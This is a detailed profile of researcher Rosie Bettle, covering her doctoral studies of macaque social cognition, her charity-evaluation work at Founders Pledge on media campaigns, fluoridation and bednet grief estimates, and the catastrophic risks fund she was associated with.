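# Rosie Bettle's career: from primate research to Founders Pledge

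## Her career in outline, Founders Pledge and its catastrophic risks fund

Rosie Bettle, listed as Rosemary in some academic records, is a researcher who studied primate minds before turning to advising donors. In March 2022 she joined Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs who have pledged money to charity. She worked there on global health and development, which covers disease and poverty in lower-income countries. Her documented work on catastrophic risk is a 2023 report on germicidal ultraviolet light and pandemics, written with Christian Ruhl. Ruhl then managed the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund), a pool of donations for reducing worldwide harm from events such as an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or a disaster caused by advanced AI.

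Bettle has a BA in Biological Sciences from Oxford, a master's in Human Evolutionary Biology from Harvard and a PhD in Biopsychology from the University of Michigan, according to the author note to Bettle and Ruhl's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light (GUV) and Disease Transmission Reduction*. The note doesn't date the degrees, but her doctoral supervisor, the psychologist Alexandra Rosati, lists her as a graduate student from 2015 to 2021 in *Alexandra Rosati CV* (August 2026). Rosati taught at Harvard until 2017 and then moved to Michigan, which probably explains why Bettle has degrees from both. Bettle's doctoral research was on how monkeys understand others.

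Founders Pledge has given Bettle two job titles. She is a "Senior Researcher" in the line above her author note, but an "Applied Researcher" in the note itself, which says she is based in London and focuses on global health and development. She also used "Applied Researcher" in her profile on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. The mismatch may mean little, since Sammy Martin, who works on catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, is also listed as an applied researcher on his team's page and as "the Senior Researcher" on his own staff page.

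### How Founders Pledge works

Founders Pledge began in 2015 as an offshoot of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs. Its founder recalls in the organisation's *10 Year Impact Report* that the idea started as a scribble in a notebook about what would happen if company founders gave a share of their stock to the most effective nonprofits. The idea suits start-up founders because most of their wealth is in shares of their own company, which they usually cannot sell until somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange.

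According to a Founders Pledge job advertisement, all members make a legally binding pledge to give a percentage of their personal proceeds to charity when they sell shares in their company. New members are therefore promising money they do not yet have, and if the company fails, the pledge yields nothing. If the sale goes through, the advisory and research staff help the member decide where the donation would do most good, and Founders Pledge then arranges the grant to the charity, at home or abroad. Members can also give to one of the organisation's funds, whose manager picks the recipients.

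According to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, as of October 2026 more than 2,300 members in over 50 countries had pledged more than $13.6 billion and donated over $2 billion. Only some of the rest will be donated, as companies are sold. Members pay no fee. Donors cover the running costs, and members supplied a little over 45% of operating expenses in 2025.

Founders Pledge calculates that for each dollar it received for its own costs in 2025, it helped move $31.10 to charities, of which $16.90, a little over half, went to opportunities its researchers had recommended. These ratios don't account for what members would have given anyway, so they are a poor guide to how much giving the organisation caused. Founders Pledge puts donations to recommended opportunities at $196 million in 2025, compared with over $323 million in its whole first decade, so the amount of money that depends on its researchers'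 judgement has grown quickly.

### What an applied researcher does

"Applied researcher" is the Founders Pledge title for staff who investigate problems and charities to recommend where donors should give. They usually start by studying a whole problem, including how much harm it does, what might reduce that harm and whether other funders have already covered it. Founders Pledge grades these studies by depth. Bettle and Ruhl called their ultraviolet report a "shallow investigation", and Bettle published a "medium" one on dental health. If the problem looks promising, researchers then look for organisations that could use more money, examine their evidence and budgets, and write a recommendation for members or for a fund. In the ultraviolet report, Bettle and Ruhl completed only the first stage and recommended looking for funding opportunities next.

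Much of the comparison relies on cost-effectiveness analysis, an estimate of how much good a programme does for each unit of money spent. This requires a common unit of good, such as the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. For example, if a programme costs $100,000 and raises the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by half a point each for a year, it produces 10,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 5,000 WELLBYs, at $20 each. A donor can compare that figure with the figure for a quite different programme if both rest on comparable assumptions.

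Disputes over these estimates centre on the assumptions, because the terms are multiplied together. In one forum exchange, for example, Bettle questioned an analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets. The analysis included the grief a family is spared when a child does not die, valued at about 7 WELLBYs on the assumption that grief lasts five years. Bettle pointed to research that found lower wellbeing among bereaved parents 18 years after the death, and she doubted that the estimate included the child's friends and neighbours. If grief lasted ten years instead of five, she wrote, and the effect on other people were one and a half times as large, the charity would presumably look three times as good.

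Her threefold figure, the product of 2 and 1.5, is best read as an upper limit. The first factor applies only to the part of the charity's benefit that comes from averting grief, and the second only to the grief of people other than the parents. Even so, two defensible changes to the inputs could alter which of two charities ranks higher, and Bettle said she had not studied the question deeply.

A second difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the donation. Bettle thought that a widely cited figure of $657 for the Freedom Fund, which works against modern slavery, was very optimistic. It was based on weaker, observational evidence and did not account for the chance that other donors would fund the best programmes within a few years, in which case an extra donation would only make those programmes start earlier.

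### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Members who would rather not choose individual charities can give to a fund. According to a reference article on the EA Forum, Founders Pledge opened its first two funds in 2020, one for global health and development and one for climate change. It added the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use in the distant future, in 2021 and the GCR Fund in 2022. The GCR Fund accepts money from the public as well as from members.

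When it launched the fund, Founders Pledge emphasised risks shaped by international stability and relations between great powers. It reasoned that hostility between powerful states worsens other dangers, including nuclear war and the careless use of new military technology. It pitched the fund both to longtermists, who hold that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do, and to donors who care mainly about people alive today. As an example of work that could appeal to both, the announcement described an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which could make military AI less destabilising in the near term and give later efforts to govern AI something to build on. The ultraviolet report involves a similar overlap between present and future benefits, since cleaner indoor air could reduce ordinary illness now and slow a catastrophic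 pandemic later.

By September 2026 the fund was part of a wider programme. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* lists the programme's aims as making large catastrophes less likely, limiting the damage if they occur and getting better at spotting new risks. Its work is divided among great power conflict and nuclear risk, AI safety and governance, biosecurity, and an experimental portfolio for work that does not fit elsewhere.

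The fund's grants start from research. In 2023 *Election Candidate*, a profile of the fund on the website of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, described a preference for "high-leverage hits-based interventions, often via policy advocacy". Hits-based donors accept that many of their grants will achieve little because they expect a few to achieve a great deal. The fund also looks for gaps that the largest donors leave because they move too slowly or face political constraints, and its staff try to start a project where no suitable one exists. The largest grant of 2025 came about this way, after Ruhl studied how to limit a nuclear war once it had begun. Founders Pledge then developed a proposal on the subject with the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis and funded it with $400,000.

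Three other grants in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* deal with AI and biological risk:

- INHR, which convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, received $200,000 for discussions of advanced AI and of the ways AI could add to biological danger.
- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 for a dialogue on AI governance among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The last three control much of the manufacturing behind advanced AI chips. The agenda includes biological risks from AI, cyber threats and export controls.
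- The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, received $150,000 to support a government placement for work on AI and biosecurity.

Together these make up $600,000 of the roughly $1.68 million that the fund granted to ten recipients in 2025. The fund is small by the standards of large foundations. Donors had contributed $10.9 million by the end of 2025, three quarters of it that year, and the fund had paid out just under $3.6 million since its launch. Founders Pledge can show that the dialogues took place and who attended, but it is very hard to measure whether they lower the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can observe a war or pandemic that they prevented.

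### Who has run the fund

Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021, according to the biography attached to his biosecurity research, and managed the GCR Fund from its start. For part of that time he held the same research title as Bettle. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced him as an applied researcher at Founders Pledge and, separately, as manager of the fund. An applied researcher investigates and makes recommendations, while a fund manager is responsible for the grants. Bettle's biographies list only the research role.

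In June 2025 Ruhl moved to the biosecurity team of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Accounts differ on whether he stopped running the fund then. Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl* and Coefficient Giving's later *Christian Ruhl* both describe the role as a past one, but Founders Pledge lists him as co-lead of the fund for 2025 and part of 2026. He seems to have kept some responsibility for it after changing employers.

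Libbie Prescott succeeded him as head of the catastrophic risks work. She trained as a molecular biologist and had been a US diplomat and a programme director at the US National Academies. Founders Pledge's announcement, *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, is undated, but she already appears as lead in *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the organisation's review of its 2025 work in the field.

The team list of September 2026 has three names: Matt Lerner, who heads research across Founders Pledge, as programme lead; Sammy Martin as applied researcher; and Eli Sepulveda as research assistant. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* listed the same three people in July. Neither list includes Bettle or Prescott, but in November 2026 Prescott's staff page, Founders Pledge's *Libbie Prescott*, still described her as overseeing the fund. One of the pages may be out of date.

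### Her present position

The evidence on Bettle consists largely of similar pages, so that conflict is a reason to treat it with care. In August and September 2026, Founders Pledge's *Global Health & Development Program* listed Katrina Sill, Caitlin McGugan and Harry Street as the team in Bettle's field and left her out. The web address of her former staff page now opens the *Our story* page. Rosati's August 2026 CV lists Bettle's current position as "Applied researcher" without an employer, although it lists one for each of Rosati's other former graduate students.

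Some evidence points the other way. Bettle's author note still describes her as an applied researcher in London, although somebody revised the neighbouring note on Ruhl after June 2025 to add his new job. This is weak evidence, since the line above Ruhl's note still gives his title as "Global Catastrophic Risks Lead". Her reports also remain in Founders Pledge's *Global health and development* research list, but so do those of outside organisations, and a published report stays up even if its author leaves.

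No later employer appears to have listed Bettle publicly, and neither she nor Founders Pledge appears to have announced a departure. March 2022 is therefore the last firm date in her employment history, and it is unknown whether she still works at Founders Pledge.

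## Her doctoral research on how monkeys understand others

As a graduate student, first at Harvard and then at Michigan, Bettle studied how well monkeys understand what others see, know and want. Rosati supervised her thesis, *The evolution of social intelligence in macaques*. Macaque species are closely related but differ widely in how aggressively their members treat one another, which makes them useful for studying how social life affects the mind. According to Rosati, Bettle received a research grant from the Leakey Foundation, which funds work on human origins. Bettle and Rosati published six journal articles and an encyclopedia entry together, some with other colleagues, and Bettle is first author of four of the articles.

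### Theory of mind and language

Bettle studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what another individual sees, knows, wants or believes. People need it to teach, to deceive and to follow a conversation. In children it develops alongside language, and it is hard to tell which depends on which. Deaf people who lack early exposure to language develop theory of mind more slowly than native signers, which suggests that language helps. But babies who readily follow an adult's gaze tend to have larger vocabularies later, so some understanding of others may come first.

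Other primates can help settle the question because they have no language. In their 2021 review, *The primate origins of human social cognition*, Bettle and Rosati reasoned that if an ability strictly requires language, no other animal should have it, but if language depends on the ability, some animals may have it without ever talking. Finding the ability in a monkey therefore shows that it doesn't require language, although language might still help children acquire it.

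Bettle and Rosati concluded that primates can understand others' goals, simple facts about what others see, and what others know, without language. In one experiment they reviewed, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide food and could also see whether a dominant rival was watching. The chimpanzee preferred to go for food that the rival had not seen being hidden. Similarly, rhesus macaques prefer to steal a grape from a person who cannot see it.

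Other abilities seem to be largely human. One is understanding how a thing looks from another position. Researchers had chimpanzees compete in pairs for two equal breadsticks, mounted so that one looked longer from the rival's side. A chimpanzee that understood the rival's view should have expected the rival to take that one, but the chimpanzees chose the same way whether or not a rival was there. Chimpanzees also failed to exploit a rival's false belief about where a banana was in a game that six-year-old children succeeded at.

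These failures are weaker evidence about language than the successes, because chimpanzees differ from people in many other ways, any of which might explain the failures. Chimpanzees also did better when researchers tracked their eyes instead of asking them to choose. Apes watched a film in which a man hunted for an actor in a gorilla suit, who had moved to a new hiding place while the man was away. When the man came back, the apes looked towards the old hiding place, as if they expected him to search there. Bettle and Rosati left open whether this shows a grasp of false belief or a simpler skill. They thought nonhuman animals probably could not act on another's false belief.

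### Following a gaze past a barrier

Bettle's own experiments mostly concerned gaze-following, or looking where another individual is looking. Many animals do this, and it can be little more than a reflex. In *Flexible gaze-following in rhesus monkeys*, Bettle and Rosati (2019) asked whether rhesus macaques also consider what the other individual can see. Most earlier evidence that they do came from contests over food. Rhesus macaques are strongly competitive, so it was possible that they used this skill only against rivals.

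Bettle and Rosati tested monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico where about 1,500 rhesus macaques roam freely and are used to people. In the first experiment, a woman stood two or three metres from a monkey, caught its attention and looked straight up for ten seconds. Some monkeys saw her with nothing overhead. Others saw her look into a box fixed above her head, so a monkey that copied her movement would see sky instead of what she was looking at. Without the box, 19 of 33 monkeys (58%) looked up, compared with 10 of 31 (32%) with it.

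The woman then walked away and gave the monkey a minute to come and look into the box. Few monkeys did, and they were no more likely to approach with a box than without one. Bettle and Rosati suspected that an overhead box was awkward to inspect, so in a second experiment, with 59 monkeys, the woman looked down behind a box on the ground. Eight of 31 monkeys (26%) approached when the box hid the spot she had looked at, compared with two of 28 (7%) when the box had no front panel and they could already see the spot.

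Both main differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 for each), and the second is based on ten animals that moved. Bettle and Rosati concluded that rhesus macaques can model another's line of sight when they aren't competing, but have little interest in seeing what the other is looking at. Children and apes in similar experiments, however, go and look.

Another problem is that the box affected more than what the woman could see. A box overhead might draw a monkey's attention away from the sky, and a closed box on the ground might be more interesting than an open frame even if nobody had looked behind it. A condition with the same closed box but with the woman looking elsewhere would have helped to separate these explanations.

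### Signals that announce a lesson

Monkeys might follow a gaze well and still miss the signals people use to show that they want to communicate. In their theory of natural pedagogy, the psychologists Gergely and Csibra propose that human infants are tuned to these signals because they help infants learn from knowledgeable adults. *Meaning as mentalization*, an article on communication and mindreading, lists three signals supported by evidence: eye contact, responses that take turns with the infant's own, and the special speech adults use with babies. Infants may recognise them at four or five months. The signals would let a child learn from an adult without first working out what the adult is thinking.

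If this sensitivity evolved for human cultural learning, monkeys should lack it. Rosati and Bettle tested this in *The evolutionary origins of natural pedagogy* (2021) and found that rhesus macaques sustained attention after nonsocial cues rather than after social, communicative ones. The result fits the theory, but rhesus macaques don't represent all other primates well. They make less eye contact than some more tolerant macaques, so their response may reflect the habits of an aggressive species rather than a general difference between humans and other animals.

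### Comparing tolerant and despotic species

Some researchers think theory of mind evolved through competition, because an animal that knows what its rivals see and want can outwit them. Others think it evolved through tolerance, because animals that can sit calmly together have more to gain from reading each other and cooperating. If the first view is right, aggressive species should do better in theory of mind tests, and if the second is right, tolerant species should.

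Rhesus and Barbary macaques make a good comparison because they live in groups of similar size and composition but differ in social style. Rhesus macaques have a steep dominance hierarchy and severe aggression, which primatologists call a despotic style, while Barbary macaques have a flatter hierarchy and make up more readily after fights. For their 2022 paper, *Sensitivity to line-of-sight in tolerant versus despotic macaques*, Bettle and Rosati repeated the overhead-box experiment with 58 Barbary macaques at Trentham Monkey Forest, a wooded park in England, and compared the results with those of the 64 rhesus macaques from 2019. They expected both species to take the box into account, and the Barbary macaques to follow gaze more often and be keener to approach.

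Among the Barbary macaques, 52% looked up when there was no box and 34% when there was one, similar to the rhesus macaques. Older animals of both species distinguished less between the two situations. The Barbary macaques did not follow gaze more often than the rhesus macaques, and only one of them approached the apparatus, compared with nine rhesus macaques. The rhesus macaques approached about as often whether or not there was a box to look into, so Bettle and Rosati suggested that these monkeys were simply more curious about new objects.

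The evidence for the Barbary macaques is weaker than the summary "both species" suggests. Analysed alone, they showed a significant effect of the box only when the statistical model allowed the effect to vary with age. The sample was also too small to show that the species are alike. The box lowered looking by about 25 percentage points in rhesus macaques and 17 in Barbary macaques, a gap of 8 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the published percentages, runs from a drop about 26 points larger in Barbary macaques to one 42 points larger in rhesus macaques. The experiment is evidence against a very large difference between the species, but it could easily have missed a moderate one in either direction.

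In a later study, *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) tested more skills. They registered their plans in advance and gave four tasks to 40 Barbary and 60 rhesus macaques, all male. Two of the tasks measured how long a monkey looked at a scene, on the principle that animals, like babies, look longer at what they don't expect.

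- **Gaze-following:** a person looked up or, as a control, down. Monkeys looked up on 37.5% of trials in the first case and 14% in the second.
- **Knowledge:** a person watched a fruit move into one of two boxes and then reached into a box. Monkeys looked for 4.0 seconds on average when she chose the empty one and 2.9 seconds when she chose correctly.
- **Goals:** a person reached for one of two objects, which then swapped places. Monkeys looked slightly longer when she reached for the other object, at 3.0 seconds against 2.8.
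- **Temperament:** an experimenter put an unfamiliar toy behind a box that seemed to contain food. About 41% of rhesus macaques approached the toy, but only 7.5% of Barbary macaques did.

When the researchers analysed individual trials, the species did not differ significantly in how well they told the two situations apart in any of the three social tasks. But when they gave each monkey a single score per task, Barbary macaques scored significantly higher than rhesus macaques on the goals task. That task also gave the weakest evidence of understanding, because the effect appeared only when the researchers pooled the species and corrected for the monkeys' greater interest in one pair of objects. Boldness did not predict how well a monkey did on the social tasks.

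This strengthens the 2022 conclusion by extending the similarity between the species to knowledge and, less clearly, to goals, where the two analyses disagreed. It also supports the earlier guess about curiosity, because rhesus macaques again approached unfamiliar objects more often and the bolder animals were no better at reading people. But the gaze task had no barrier, so the study did not retest whether Barbary macaques account for another's line of sight, which was the weak point in 2022.

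The tolerant Barbary macaques were also more likely to pass all three social tasks. Twelve of 34 (35%) did so, compared with seven of 59 rhesus macaques (12%). However, any positive score counted as a pass, so a monkey that understood nothing would have had roughly an even chance of passing each looking-time task. Individual scores can also be unstable. Diaz, Hernández-Pacheco and Rosati (2025), in *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi-free-ranging rhesus monkeys*, set out to test 204 rhesus macaques twice, a year apart, and found that gaze-following was only weakly repeatable. The comparison of group averages is therefore more trustworthy than the count of monkeys that passed all three tasks.

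All these experiments used a human demonstrator in a neutral setting. Schwob and colleagues noted that Barbary macaques might do better on cooperative tasks and rhesus macaques on competitive ones, so the two accounts of how theory of mind evolved could still each be partly right.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Many results of this kind have a simpler explanation. An animal might respond to what it can see, such as the direction of a face, and learn what usually happens next, without representing anybody's mind. Bettle and Rosati thought this might be true of capuchins, marmosets and Tonkean macaques in contests over food. Some gaze-following in rhesus macaques also looks automatic. *Rhesus monkeys use both eye and head gaze* found that when a computer-generated monkey turned its head, the attention of the monkeys watching it shifted quickly, much like a reflex.

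Bettle's barrier experiments are evidence against the reflex version of this explanation. The woman made the same movement whether or not there was a box, so monkeys that merely copied her should have responded the same way each time. But the experiments don't rule out that the monkeys followed a more complex rule, such as not looking for anything beyond a solid object when somebody looks towards it. A monkey could learn that rule without any concept of seeing.

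Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied what a person had seen earlier. Drayton and Santos (2017), in *Do rhesus macaques, Macaca mulatta, understand what others know when gaze following?*, had an actor look into the distance as if surprised. If the actor had already seen the nearest object in that direction, monkeys were quicker to search for something else that might have caused the surprise. The direction of the actor's gaze could not explain this, since only the actor's past experience differed. A rule about faces and eyes also would not explain why rhesus macaques prefer to steal food from a quiet container over a noisy one when a person is facing away, but show no preference when the person is facing them and has already noticed them.

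The monkeys' failures are informative too. If they had learned only that people reach for food where they last saw it, they would expect a person to reach for the old place after somebody had secretly moved the food, as they would if they understood false beliefs. Rhesus macaques instead seem to expect nothing in particular in that case. Sceptics can propose a narrower rule that fits, and excluding every such rule is difficult. But the evidence as a whole favours the view that rhesus macaques keep track of what others have and haven't seen, without understanding that others can be wrong.

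### Methods in the papers

The papers also show practical research skills, though Bettle shared the work with her co-authors. In the barrier experiments, she and Rosati assigned monkeys to conditions at random and had two people score the videos independently. The scorers didn't know which version a monkey had seen when they judged whether it had looked up, and they agreed closely. Bettle and Rosati then compared statistical models with and without each factor, such as age, sex or species, to see whether adding it improved the fit. For the 2022 paper, they also took advice from a statistical consulting service at Michigan, and a university research grant to Bettle helped pay for the study.

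For the 2021 review, Bettle and Rosati had to reconcile often conflicting results from apes, monkeys, lemurs and children. For instance, they cited experiments in which young infants seemed to understand false beliefs, but added that several later studies had failed to replicate them.

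## Her research on global health charities

At Founders Pledge, Bettle again had to reconcile conflicting studies, this time to help decide where money should go. She posted long reports on mass media campaigns and dental health on the EA Forum, and defended and sometimes revised them in the comments. She also helped to choose grants, writing in a comment from about late 2023 that she co-managed Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which is separate from the GCR Fund. Its recent grants included one to speed up the roll-out of malaria vaccines and one to Family Empowerment Media (FEM), which uses Nigerian radio to inform people about contraception. She was especially interested in work that other funders might miss, for example because it was hard to test in a randomised trial.

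### Radio and television campaigns

Health campaigns on radio or television are hard to test in this way. Development Media International (DMI) broadcasts health advice in poor countries. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had decided not to prioritise DMI because there was limited evidence that its campaigns reduced child deaths. In *Mass media interventions probably deserve more attention*, Bettle replied that trials of broadcasts would probably give weak results even if the broadcasts worked.

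Anybody within range can listen to a radio station, so researchers testing broadcasts have to randomise whole areas instead of individuals, as they could in a drug trial. They also have to prevent broadcasts from spilling over between areas. Burkina Faso suits such trials because its local stations broadcast in many languages. However, people in the same area tend to have similar incomes and use the same clinics, so surveying more of them adds little information. The number of areas matters most, and it is limited by how many suitable stations a country has.

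The largest such trial, which Sarrassat and colleagues published in 2018, covered 14 areas. From March 2012 to January 2015, DMI broadcast in seven of them, urging parents to seek treatment for signs of pneumonia, malaria and severe diarrhoea. Deaths of children under five fell from 125.1 to 85.1 per 1,000 live births in the campaign areas and from 93.3 to 58.5 in the others. After adjustment, the researchers found no difference between the groups (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.22).

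Bettle calculated the trial's power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The trial by Sarrassat and colleagues had that much power only to detect a 20% fall in child deaths, which Bettle thought was far too much to expect. For a 5% fall, she put the power at 2.7% using a formula and about 10% using simulations. At the usual significance threshold, a trial of a useless campaign would wrongly show a benefit about 2.5% of the time, so if the power was 2.7%, the trial could hardly distinguish a 5% fall from no effect.

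She was right that the result doesn't show that the campaign failed, since the confidence interval easily includes a 5% fall in deaths. But it also includes a rise, so the case for the campaign has to rest on other evidence. Bettle relied on clinic records. Consultations for under-fives rose by 40% in the campaign areas in the first year and by 21% in the others. Using a time-series model, the researchers estimated that the campaign increased consultations by 35%, considerably more than the raw counts suggest. They also estimated that it increased new antenatal attendances by 6% and births at health facilities by 7%. Bettle warned that the campaign areas had started out worse off, so some of their improvement might have happened anyway.

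She thought the strongest evidence that a campaign can change behaviour came from a later trial of family planning broadcasts in Burkina Faso, by Glennerster and colleagues. The trial covered five million people, and eight of 16 local radio stations ran the campaign for two and a half years. The researchers also gave radios to about 1,500 women who had none, half of them in campaign areas. In those areas, modern contraceptive use was 5.8 percentage points higher among women given a radio than among those who were not (p = 0.030). In the other areas, getting a radio lowered contraceptive use by 5.2 points (p = 0.039), so ordinary programming seems to have discouraged it. Family planning consultations were 32% higher in the campaign areas.

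Banerjee and colleagues avoided the problem of randomising areas by inviting young adults to screenings of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about HIV, or of a placebo series. Viewers of the drama were 3.1 percentage points more likely to get tested for HIV, and the women among them were 55% less likely to test positive for chlamydia, although condom use did not rise. Bettle gave this trial less weight because people at home might not watch the programme, and because the researchers measured many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

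The effects need not be large, because broadcasting is cheap. Bettle's model of the cost of saving a child's life can be written as:

cost per life saved = C ÷ (N × B × E)

DMI's child survival campaign cost about $3.38 million in its first year and reached 480,000 pregnant women and parents of young children, at about $7 per person. If 2% of them changed their behaviour and one death was averted for every 100 who did, the campaign would save 96 lives at about $35,200 each. That cost narrowly meets the lowest standard Founders Pledge then used, $38,571 per life, which it set by comparison with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families.

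In March 2023, Bettle added a correction noting that the $7 included the cost of running the trial. Without the trial, the cost was around £0.11 per person, according to a private communication she cited. If both figures cover the same people, a campaign could meet the standard with an effect roughly fifty times smaller than it would need at $7. She kept the $7 in her calculation to be conservative.

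Bettle estimated that FEM was about 26 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. Her estimate included a 5% chance, which she called subjective, that FEM's broadcasts would change social norms for eight years. Without any lasting benefits, the estimate was 23 times. Founders Pledge had given FEM a grant before she published the report.

Bettle later became more cautious about DMI's child survival programme, writing in a comment that Founders Pledge had lowered its rating from 12 times GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness to four times. To allow for the uncertainty of the Sarrassat trial, Founders Pledge had multiplied the effect by 0.30 for doubts about the result and by 0.54 for doubts that it would hold elsewhere, which left about 16%. In her original report, she had taken off 30%, and a further 20% from the estimate of deaths averted, which left 56%. Her argument that the trial lacked the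 statistical power to rule out a benefit still stands, but the trial was also too small to support a confident estimate of the benefit.

Bettle listed several conditions for a media campaign to succeed, and did not recommend funding such campaigns in general. People must be able to act on the advice, so clinics or contraceptives have to be available already. The campaign should also tell them something new that they want to know. She contrasted the African campaigns with Change4Life, a British healthy-living campaign that seems to have failed, perhaps because people already knew that fruit and vegetables were good for them. Local writers, trusted speakers and enough airtime for people to remember the message also help. These conditions are plausible, but Bettle acknowledged that researchers had not systematically tested the main features of campaigns against each other.

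Other people working on such campaigns used her research. Rethink Priorities interviewed her and three other experts for *Family Empowerment Media*, a review of FEM's record and cost-effectiveness. In *Mass media interventions' high potential, and why they shouldn't be overlooked*, a co-founder of the nonprofit NOVAH praised the work she did "while at Founders Pledge", which suggests she had left by then.

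### Fluoride in salt, milk and water

Untreated tooth decay is the most common health condition in the world, but it rarely kills, so funders who focus on preventing deaths tend to pass over it. Bettle argued that it should be a priority in *Oral healthcare in LMIC is a promising new cause area*, where LMIC stands for low- and middle-income countries. She cited a survey of 1,850 adults in south-east Iran, in which 55% had had toothache in the previous six months, and 42% of those called it severe or very severe. Many countries also have few dentists. Chad had three, compared with 12,751 in Belgium, which had fewer people.

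Bettle thought the standard measure of disease burden understated the pain of toothache. It gave toothache a weight of 0.01, the same as mild acne, compared with 0.441 for migraine. The weights come from surveys asking people which of two conditions is less healthy, and most respondents seem to have been Europeans, who can usually see a dentist before toothache becomes severe.

Fluoride prevents decay by strengthening tooth enamel. Adding it to water works well where people have piped water, but only 24% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had it in 2015. Bettle therefore preferred adding fluoride to milk, which schools can hand out, and salt, which many countries already fortify with iodine. In Chile, children who drank fluoridated milk had 41% fewer decayed, missing or filled teeth than a comparison group, though the study was not fully randomised. Researchers had reported that decay fell by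 40% in Uruguay and 84% in Jamaica after those countries introduced fluoridated salt, at an average cost of $0.06 per person a year.

To express the benefit in WELLBYs, Bettle averaged two estimates of how much chronic pain lowers life satisfaction, 0.2 and 0.5 points. She then cut the result by 80% because some dental problems are mild or clear up on their own, which left 0.07 points for a year. She estimated that fluoridating salt or milk would cost about $31 per WELLBY in the first year and $2 in later years, compared with $199 for GiveDirectly. She calculated that even if fluoridated salt worked only a tenth as well as it had in Uruguay, it would cost $167 per WELLBY in the first year and $21 in later years.

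The 0.07 figure is the weakest part of the estimate, since neither source measured dental pain and Bettle called it "very rough". There was also a practical obstacle, because she found no salt fluoridation programme in Africa, and GAIN, a nutrition charity that works on iodised salt, had shown little interest in adding fluoride.

A forum commenter objected that fluoride is probably harmful to the rest of the body, including the brain, and that toothpaste delivers it to the teeth more directly. The commenter added that regulators warn of a drug's possible side effects even when the evidence for them is weak. Bettle replied that most studies linking fluoride to neurological harm compared whole populations, which might differ in many other ways. She cited a review that found no neurological damage at low or adequate levels in drinking water and very weak evidence of damage at high levels. She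 therefore counted the harm as zero, provided programmes operate only where natural fluoride is low.

This condition rules out some of the places where she thought the need was greatest. Niger, Mali and Ethiopia were among the ten countries where she had identified dental care as most neglected, but all three have groundwater with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, enough to damage teeth. A programme would have to test the water district by district.

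More recent reviews broadly support her position on water. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Optimal concentration of water fluoridation in the UK* (2025), which England's Chief Medical Officer requested, water with 0.7 to 1.2 milligrams of fluoride per litre reduces decay in children and adults. Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues concluded in *Water fluoridation today* (2026) that there is no risk to health below 1.5 milligrams per litre. That is a strong claim, and a society that promotes fluoridation distributes the paper. Neither review establishes how much fluoride is safe in salt or milk, where the dose depends on how much a person consumes and how much fluoride they get from other sources.

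Her preference for milk and salt has held up less well. In *International consensus on fluoride programmes for Early Childhood Caries prevention*, from 2024, a panel of experts agreed that fluoride in milk, salt, tablets or drops was no longer a priority in nurseries and similar settings. The panel preferred supervised brushing with fluoride toothpaste, which it considered largely feasible in poorer countries too. This weakens the case for milk programmes for young children, but it doesn't rule out fluoridating the salt that a whole population buys. Bettle had noted that a year's supply of toothpaste cost the poorest 30% of Kenyan households almost 11 days' spending. A brushing programme would therefore probably have to provide it.

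### Grief and the value of bednets

As described earlier, Bettle challenged an estimate of the grief that bednets avert. She did so in a comment on a November 2022 forum post in which the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, recommended StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression through group therapy in Uganda and Zambia. The estimate came from *The elephant in the bednet*, a report from earlier that month by three of the institute's researchers, Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022). Bettle challenged it even though she liked StrongMinds and planned to donate to it.

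In the full version on the EA Forum, Plant and colleagues started from a British finding that a child's death lowers life satisfaction by 0.72 points in the first year. They assumed that grief lasts five years, halved the result, presumably because grief fades, and multiplied it by the 4.03 other people in an average household:

0.72 × 5 × 0.5 × 4.03 ≈ 7.3 WELLBYs per death

At $3,000 for each death prevented, this comes to 2.4 WELLBYs per $1,000 donated. Bettle's changes would triple it to 7.2.

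McGuire answered that the estimate was shallow but probably generous. It counted a two-year-old sibling's grief as equal to a parent's, and it relied on data from rich countries, where a child's death is rarer and perhaps more of a shock. Some of his colleagues also argued that preventing a death only postpones the grief, because everyone eventually dies. He didn't expect doubling or halving the figure to change the institute's priorities.

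Bettle accepted that very young siblings might be less affected, but thought the effects on friends, neighbours and frightened parents nearby could offset this. She also thought losing a child was worse than losing the same person decades later. She cited a study in which bereaved parents had 1.67 times the usual risk of psychiatric hospitalisation, but acknowledged that such studies might overstate the effect of grief. Her evidence suggests that five years is short for parents, but she had less evidence about the rest of the household.

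On the assumptions most favourable to saving lives, tripling the grief component would raise the total for bednets only from 90 WELLBYs per $1,000 to about 95, because most of the total comes from the extra years that people live. On the least favourable assumptions, death is not bad for the person who dies, and the total comes only from averted grief and higher incomes. It would rise from 6.7 to about 11.5, moving bednets above GiveDirectly (8) but leaving them far below StrongMinds (77).

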